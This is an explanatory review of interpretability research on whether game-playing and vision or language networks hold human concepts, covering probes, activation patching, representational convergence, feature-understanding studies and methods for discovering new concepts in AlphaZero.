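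In a language model, the features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, and broke it down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and random features changed 1%. The features most important to the probe and those most important to the model overlapped by about 12%.

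Watching how a program plays can help show whether it uses a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this with an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. They studied nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, in which two stones share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and connects the stones.

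Lovering and colleagues fitted probes for all nine patterns and subtracted the score of a control probe fitted to boards with shuffled cells. They also built boards on which the program could win only by using a helpful pattern correctly. By the end of training, the probes could detect these patterns and the program could win with them. During training, play improved before the probe scores did, apparently because the search found the patterns first and the network learned them from the search. The team names as a limitation that they did not test whether failing to represent a pattern on a particular board causes the program to misplay it.

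To settle that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the network's move changes. McGrath and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. Changing the position usually changes more than one concept. For example, when a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally computes, and the later layers may produce nonsense.

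Activation patching eases the second difficulty by using activations that the network has computed for another position. Jenner and colleagues (2024) applied it to Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece removed. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the difference would depend on more than simple rules of thumb. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell.

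The squares to which pieces would move later in the winning line had unusually large effects. Probes could also predict the third move of that line from the activations. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the activations contain information about future moves and that the choice of move depends on it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) calls probing and then intervening a two-step recipe, and follows it for networks that plan routes.

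Researchers can also test a probe's direction by changing the network's activations along it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes to read the colour of each square from a transformer that predicts moves in a board game. It then shifts the activations as if a square had a different colour and checks whether the predicted moves change to fit the edited board. Such tests can fail even when a probe reads its concept well. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that the middle layers of a language model trained on a board game have a clear direction for whose turn it is, but steering along it did not by itself determine the move.

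### Causal tests of chess concepts

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, came closest to testing the kind of concept that McGrath and colleagues probed for. They fed the activations from each of Leela's 15 layers into its policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer's activations produced the correct move, but the full network played a different one. The correct move was often a sacrifice, and the move played instead was usually a quiet move.

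The team repeated Jenner and colleagues' patching and probes and found that Leela's look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. They suspected that the cause was a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used Stockfish 8's terms again, this time calculating how much each legal move would change a term such as king safety. They then averaged these changes, weighted by the probability that a layer gave to each move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while the last ones increasingly favoured safe play.

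The team then changed the activations to weaken this preference. In the best version, the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Changing the activations in random directions helped far less.

Stockfish's threat term, which people wrote in the 2010s or earlier, thus points to a direction that changes a modern network's moves in the expected way. This supports the view that such networks use something like the human concept of a threat. But Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal tests on only one network, and they derived their directions from the moves it preferred, without fitting a probe for threats. They also note that the network probably has features that do not closely match Stockfish's terms.

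*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a probe's score can stay high while the network does not use the concept. The team studied Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts the moves a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. Maia-2 is not superhuman, but it is useful for this test because researchers can change the rating while keeping the position and the network fixed. The team selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one.

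They fitted probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating, but the share of best moves rose from 14.4% at ratings below 1200 to 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Some of this gap exists because the team deliberately chose positions where the rating makes a difference. Even so, probes can detect a concept almost perfectly in a network that then plays as if the concept were absent.

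Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the representation into a move. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the representation already contained the information needed for a good move. In another test, they strengthened features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to the relevant concepts, and the share rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

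These experiments make it likely that chess networks use some human concepts. But none of them tested the probes that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero, so the evidence for any one of the 209 concepts is still correlational.

### What a failed probe shows

A low score is also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a layer that marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A probe would need a weight for every square where a queen might stand. Because training penalizes each weight, the probe may keep weights for only the most common squares and miss queens on the rest, even though the layer contains the complete answer.

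Some concepts also mix facts with judgement. Stockfish's score for threats depends on which threats exist and on how serious its programmers thought each one was. If a network identified every threat but weighed them differently, a probe for that score would still do poorly. The team suspects that something like this happened with AlphaZero, because probes for specific threats, such as the capture of the queen, did better than the probe for the general score.

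A probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six strategic concepts in the large transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to play without search. Their labels came from a standard test suite of only 1,500 positions. For knight outposts (squares from which enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away), a sparse linear method reached an accuracy of 83.6%. A small neural network used as a probe reached only 62.3%, even though it had access to more of the activations. A more flexible probe with more information should be able to do at least as well, so this one probably had too few examples to learn from. Someone using only that probe might have concluded that the transformer barely represents outposts.

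A network can rely on information that probes struggle to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects influenced the answer, although probes could hardly read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

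A failed probe is stronger evidence that a system lacks a concept when the system also behaves as if it lacks it. In Hex, a dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Lovering and colleagues found that probes detected dead cells less well than most other patterns, and that the fully trained program still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. Filling a dead cell does no harm when the game is already decided, so training gave little reward for learning the concept, though human players can use it to simplify a position. A program can therefore play well without a concept that people find valuable, if its training never rewarded learning it.

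### From shared concepts to new ones

McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in the network and inferred that researchers might find more. Their results support the part of this inference about method, because they show that researchers can use simple tools to get meaningful information out of a superhuman system's network. A chemist similarly checks an instrument on a known sample before trusting it with an unknown one. If every probe had failed, there would have been little reason to trust the same tools with unfamiliar concepts.

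The results are much weaker evidence about whether there is anything new to find, because a probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already defined. The variation that the probes leave unexplained doesn't measure machine-only knowledge either. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained, and that quarter could come from the penalty on the probe's weights, information the network stores in a nonlinear form, Stockfish's own quirks, or the network's better understanding of chess. As the queen captures show, even a consistent disagreement may have an ordinary cause.

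McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, which let them compare all the checkpoints on the same material. But if AlphaZero's most original ideas appear mainly in positions that people seldom reach, human games are a poor place to look for them.

Even if new concepts exist, they may be harder to interpret than familiar ones. This study used concepts that programmers had managed to write as short functions, which favours ideas that are simple to state. When the team broke down the activations without human labels, they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers. By contrast, *Chessformer* (2026) describes a sample of features from MAIA-3, a chess transformer, as highly interpretable. But the Maia models learn to predict human moves, so it is less surprising that people recognise their concepts.

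Testing for human concepts first therefore helps researchers decide where to spend effort. The results gave them a reason to continue with AlphaZero, and McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether it could teach people something they didn't already know. Answering that question takes a different kind of test. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of Schut and colleagues' study, required a candidate concept to help another AI system learn and to differ from what appears in human games. Neither requirement depends on anyone having a name for the concept.

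## Whether stronger systems move towards human concepts or away from them

AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, but it is only one system. If representations become less human as systems improve, the fact that today's networks pass a test is weak evidence about later ones, and the systems people could learn the most from would be the hardest to interpret. If stronger systems instead move towards concepts that people have or can easily learn, today's tools should keep working.

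### Olah's curve

Chris Olah conjectures that models move towards human concepts as they approach human level, then away from them as they surpass it. Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents this as a curve of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, and interpretability rises until the model reaches roughly human level. Beyond that, Olah expects the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien", so interpretability falls again.

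Olah's evidence for the rise was that he had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He had no comparable evidence for the final fall. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only from self-play, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that Go players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this view the fall is gradual, and useful abstractions take more and more work to learn.

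Another commenter, Daniel Filan, thought even the evidence for the rise was weak. He said that researchers did not know how the classifiers built their apparently human concepts, and that an unrestricted search for the image that most activates a given unit tends to produce something bizarre. He also pointed out that a system's concepts can be simple but hard to recover, just as people easily understand their own concepts but neuroscientists cannot read them off the wiring of a brain. Hubinger suggested that the final fall may only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that someone with help from AI tools might keep up for longer.

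### What each stage would look like in measurements

Besides probing for human concepts, researchers can take features from the network and test whether people understand them. Probes could find every human concept they look for in a network that also has thousands of features nobody can interpret. Tests of the network's own features would therefore probably reveal a move towards alien concepts before probes did.

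A feature that people fail to understand could be confused or alien. To tell which, we need a measurement that does not involve people, such as whether separately trained networks arrive at similar representations. There are many ways to get a concept slightly wrong, so confused concepts should differ from one network to the next, while crisp ones should recur. Olah's curve would then predict roughly the following pattern.

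| Stage | Do people understand the features? | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models | Yes | Yes |
| Confused concepts | Poorly | Little |
| Crisp, human-like concepts | Well | Strongly |
| Crisp, alien concepts | Poorly | Strongly |

Much of the evidence for convergence is only about agreement between networks, so strong networks might agree with one another and still have concepts that people do not share.

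### Reasons to expect convergence

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads different learners to certain concepts. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything that matters about it from a distance follows from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any learner that has to predict the gas with limited resources has a reason to find those quantities. If most of the world is like this, people and machines should end up with many of the same concepts.

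In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false, a system's internal concepts could not faithfully represent what human words mean, and interpretability would yield at best weak rules of thumb that generalise badly. Even if the hypothesis is true, machines may have concepts that people lack. Temperature was a good summary of a gas before anyone had a clear concept of it, and a system with more data or computing power could find other summaries that people have not. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect that people could learn them.

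Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. They give three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

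They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of separate events. A common way to train a network is to have it distinguish things that occur close together in time from things that do not. The ideal solution makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the PMI is log 5 ≈ 1.6. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover this case.

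To measure similarity in real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of each caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

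One of their examples does include a comparison with people. They derived one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images, and another from language models. Both roughly matched how similar or different people perceive colours to be.

### Disputes over the measure of similarity

Several 2026 studies question how much these scores show. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. With a fixed number of examples, some measures rate wider representations as more similar even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 opportunities for a match by chance, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

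Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold τ that scores for unrelated representations rarely exceed. If the raw score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. With τ = 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

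They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities in a dataset at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles in the set. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets, so the method can detect fine agreement where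 it exists. The score between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the set. The researchers also found that newer language models' agreement with vision models no longer rose with their scores on reasoning tests.

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the critics' tests differ in strictness. Keeping k at 10 in a much larger set means comparing much smaller neighbourhoods, which explains at least part of the fall. They also attribute the disappearance of the global trend partly to calibrating the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, this turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), but the calibrated trend kept its sign when they compared the middle or last layers directly. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges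 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers evidence for global convergence from spanning trees, which connect all the items in a dataset by the shortest possible set of links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

Networks can also have similar representations for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on centred kernel alignment, a measure of representational similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similarity between representations does not establish what they are about. For example, networks that predict race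 from X-rays might have closely matching representations because they all rely on how hospital staff take the images.

The critics and defenders of convergence mostly agree that vision and language models share broad categories. This gives convergence some support, but people already have words for broad categories. New knowledge is more likely to lie in the finer structure, where the evidence that vision and language models agree is weakest.

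### How well people understand the features of vision models

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested directly whether people understand what networks have learned. They compared six image networks of the same general design. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from images with human labels. The other four were foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. All were about the same size except ViT-S, which was smaller.

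The team fitted a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of each network. For each of 559 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible.

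In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect choice. In the other, they described the feature in a short phrase. A separate model rated how well the description fitted the images (plausibility, with chance at 0.19), and the team measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The last column below gives the share of features that reappeared when the team refitted the sparse autoencoder from a different random start.

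| Network | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 76.6% |

People understood the features of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, but they did not always realise this. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest location score.

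Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may owe part of their success to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the last part of Olah's curve. The DINOv2 results offer a little support, since its features were the hardest to locate but also the most likely to reappear, as one would expect if they were alien concepts rather than confused ones. But they reappeared within a single network, which is much weaker evidence than reappearing in a different one.

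A more ordinary explanation for the results could also be that features spread across an image are harder to locate. The best predictor of how well people understood a network was how concentrated its features were in small parts of the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. A feature that responds to a whole scene, such as an indoor setting, could be familiar to people and still be hard to mark with a click. The participants were members of the public in sessions of 10 to 13 minutes, so the study cannot show what an expert could learn with practice.

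The title's claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated goes further than the data. Location scores had a correlation of −0.48 with classification accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at dividing images into regions. Plausibility had correlations of −0.60 and −0.77 with the same two abilities. None of these is statistically significant, but with only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in size to reach significance. The data fit both no relationship and a fairly strong tendency for better networks to be harder to understand. An earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), which Colin and colleagues describe, compared nine networks and also found that more capable ones were not necessarily more interpretable. However, its participants could often answer by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, people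 still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, where guessing would give 50%.

The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate networks process images less like people do. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks matched human judgements of visual similarity without being trained to do so. Colin and colleagues cite work in which training networks to match such judgements improved image search but could harm classification, so a network that matches people more closely is not always more accurate. In their own data, people understood a network better if it matched their judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching them on fine visual detail made no clear difference.

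### Which results apply to superhuman systems

Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned from human data, which may be why they resemble each other and people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to build systems that imitate people, which adds a further bias. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality in general. AlphaZero is specialised, so their argument does not cover it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to game-playing programs than image or language models are.

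Scientific models are a better test, because many learn from simulations or measurements of matter. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. This suggests that convergence does not depend on human data. But the study did not test whether the shared representations match concepts that chemists use, and it appeared before Gröger and colleagues' correction, so part of the agreement may be a statistical artifact.

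Edamadaka and colleagues also found that on structures very unlike the models' training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement can therefore mean that none of the models has learned much about the inputs. Before treating it as a sign of a real concept, researchers should check that the models also predict well on the same inputs.

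AlphaZero is a more direct test. Probes could still read Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero's network at the end of training, so becoming stronger did not erase this human concept. Filan's comment suggests a similar check in Go. Mathematicians have worked out an exact theory of the late endgame, which gives researchers a precise human concept to look for in a superhuman network. As far as he knew, nobody had established whether Go programs have learned it.

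## Finding concepts that have no human name

Probes need labelled examples, which nobody can supply for a concept that no person has. So the researcher has to start from the network's activations and then work out whether the structure in them means anything.

### Breaking activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt in their AlphaZero study, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method takes a table Z, with one row for each example and one column for each activation, and looks for two smaller tables, W and F, whose product comes close to Z:

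Z ≈ WF.

Each row of F is a factor, a group of activations that tend to rise together. W records how strongly each factor is present in each example. For instance, the factors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can rebuild the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 3). The first example is twice the first factor, the second is three times the second factor, and the third is the first factor plus three times the second. No entry in F or W may be negative, so factors cannot cancel each other, and each one tends to resemble a part of the whole.

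McGrath and colleagues linked some of the factors to AlphaZero's choice of move, and in the journal version they report several factors that people can interpret. They also identified which board features most often accompany a single activation, which helps mainly in the early layers.

An unexplained factor is hard to use because the method selects factors only for how well they rebuild the activations. A factor may have no effect on AlphaZero's play, or grandmasters may have known about it for a century. Schut and colleagues therefore built a procedure that starts from AlphaZero's choice of plan and tests each candidate concept for usefulness and novelty.

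### Extracting a vector from AlphaZero's search

The first step is to choose positions. In the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They started the games from a variety of standard openings because the trained program, on the same hardware, always plays the same way from the same position. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, chose different moves. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means the final version would score about 61% of the points against the earlier one. Both are very strong, so their disagreements probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

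For each position, the team runs the tree search and compares the line it selects with worse lines. A line counts as worse if its estimated value is at least 0.2 lower or if the search visited it clearly less often. This rule excludes lines that the search rates about as highly as the selected one, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference. The preferred line may increase the concept, for example by making the pieces more active. It may also avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse line. In the first case, the team looks for the vector v that minimises

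‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where T is 5 or 10 moves. In the second case, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the norm ‖v‖₁ sets most entries of v to zero, as it did for the probes' weights. AlphaZero's network sees each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, which changes with every move. When a concept concerns only one player, the team therefore compares every second position.

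As printed, the problem is solved by the zero vector, which is useless. It turns every comparison into 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and no vector has a smaller norm. Forbidding the zero vector would not help, because if v satisfies the inequalities then so does v/2, at half the norm. The usual remedy is to require a margin, such as v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ + 1. The preprint and its appendix give neither a margin nor any other way of fixing the size of v, and name only the standard software used to solve the problem. The team's program must have included a condition missing from the formula, and anyone repeating the study would have to guess it.

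With a margin of 1, a small invented example shows how the method works. The layer has three activations, and there are two comparisons.

| Preferred line | Worse line | Difference | Condition on v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −2, 0) | v₁ − 2v₂ ≥ 1 |

With the first comparison alone, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) are tied, since both satisfy it with a norm of 1. The second alone would give (0, −½, 0), which has a norm of only ½. When both must hold, the best solution is v = (1, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first activation measures. Each extra comparison rules out some accidental explanations, so Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with several worse lines that branch off at different points.

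The real problem is much less constrained, because one position provides at most a few dozen comparisons while layer 19 has 16,384 activations. Some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities, so finding one is weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, and they use two filters to remove these.

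### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

The first filter follows from the team's definition of a concept as something another learner can acquire and use. For each vector, the team searches AlphaZero's games for prototypes, other positions where the same vector satisfies the inequalities at every step. It splits these randomly into training and test sets.

The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. It should understand chess but not the concept, so the team takes the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then adjust the student's network to minimise

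Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, and πₜ and πₛ are the move probabilities of teacher and student. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. Finally, the team counts how often student and teacher choose the same move in the test prototypes, which the student has not seen.

Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so a second student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's move probabilities. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes of that concept than students trained on random positions. After only 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

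The students who learned from prototypes also improved more on random positions. Prototypes may be better teaching material than average positions, perhaps because the right plan matters more in them. If so, some of the students' improvement on the concept could come from getting better at chess in general.

The 20% rule removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. A network with almost no training would disagree with AlphaZero nearly everywhere, so the team presumably considered only checkpoints that already played reasonable chess. If so, most of the vectors failed because the student already played the prototypes well, not because it couldn't learn from them, which suggests that AlphaZero learned most of what the method finds fairly early in training.

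Passing this filter also does not guarantee that people can learn the concept. The student has the same architecture and early training as its teacher, so it may learn something that a person would find meaningless. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* lists this difference between AI and human learners among the factors that may have affected the later test with four grandmasters. All four solved more puzzles after studying prototypes.

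### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is about novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they used a singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is

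(error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions),

where each error is the smallest possible squared distance between v and a weighted sum of the k directions. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction can rebuild only the first entry, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is 0.28. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried.

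The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching filter. Of every 1,000 initial vectors, about 24 passed the teaching filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty filter is biased towards AlphaZero because every vector comes from positions in AlphaZero's own games. A familiar concept could get a positive score if it matters more often in the kinds of positions AlphaZero tends to reach. Scoring vectors for well-known concepts the same way would show how often this happens.

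Schut and colleagues offer more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new. They compare the ranks of the two sets of activations, where a set's rank is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1 because they point the same way, and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2.

| | Input | Layer 19 (end of trunk) | Layer 20 (value head) | Layer 21 (value head) | Layer 23 (policy head) |
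|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the network's activations span 412 more directions on AlphaZero's games than on human games, a difference of about 5%. The team used this number of directions, called the rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the difference is largest. They rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, because the raw description of the board has a slightly lower rank in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

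But the rank of the input does not capture how the parts of a position combine. Suppose a position has two features, a and b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the network computes a third number that is 1 only when both are present. In one set of games the features never occur together, and in the other they sometimes do.

| | Inputs (a, b) | Rank of inputs | Activations (a, b, both) | Rank of activations |
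|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Second set | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The two sets of inputs have the same rank, but the second set has an extra direction inside the network. That direction could be a discovery or a familiar idea that applies to a combination the first set of players happened to avoid. The higher rank in AlphaZero's games is consistent with either.

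The rank also depends on the sample, since adding positions can raise it but never lower it. Neither set comes close to the maximum at layer 19, so both ranks might grow with more games. Comparing two separate samples of grandmaster games would show how large a difference arises by chance. Even if AlphaZero's games have the higher rank, human games may contain directions that AlphaZero's lack.

The rank evidence therefore shows that AlphaZero's games activate its network in somewhat more ways than human games do. This makes AlphaZero's games a sensible place to search for new ideas, but we can infer little from it about how many they contain.

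### Checking the method on known concepts

The team could not check the new vectors against a correct answer, so they tested the method on concepts that already have labels. They fitted vectors to some positions and measured how often the inequalities held in others. Their preprint gives these averages for layer 19.

| Type of concept | Inequalities hold in test positions |
|---|---|
| Presence of a piece, such as a queen | 99% |
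| Terms in Stockfish's evaluation | 76% |
| Themes in the Strategic Test Suite | 92% |
| Openings (general) | 100% |

The Strategic Test Suite is closest to what the method has to find. It is a collection of puzzles grouped by theme, such as knight outposts or open files, with 100 positions for each theme. The team compared AlphaZero's preferred lines with worse ones, as they did in the search for new concepts. The method came close to its full accuracy with only 10 to 25 examples. The 92% figure is slightly puzzling, because the appendix of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also lists results for each of the 14 themes, and these average about 99%, a difference that rounding cannot explain.

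The figure for Stockfish's terms is low partly because some of them contain no concept to find. Sandmann and colleagues point out that Stockfish's endgame values for queens and for space are zero in every position. All six corresponding vectors scored only 30% at layer 19, which lowers the average.

To check that the network also uses these vectors, the team changed AlphaZero's activations from z to

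(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the strength of the concept. They then looked at whether the network, without search, chose the correct move more often in puzzles on the same theme. It did, and the vectors with the highest test accuracy helped the most.

The best value of β was only 0.01. With α = 0.5, for example, the formula halves the activations and adds a vector 0.5% of their original length. Halving the activations might by itself change the network's moves, so a comparison with random directions would make the result more convincing. In a trial on two of the themes, raising β from 0.01 to 2 lowered the score at layer 23 from 59.4 to 40.3.

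### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues' method needs a system that compares plans, and few systems outside games come with a tree search. A sparse autoencoder needs only activations, which it learns to rewrite as a sum of a few entries from its dictionary. In a common version, it takes the activations z, computes a list f of feature values, none of them negative, and minimises

‖z − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

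Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and the corresponding entry of f measures how strongly that direction is present. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features.

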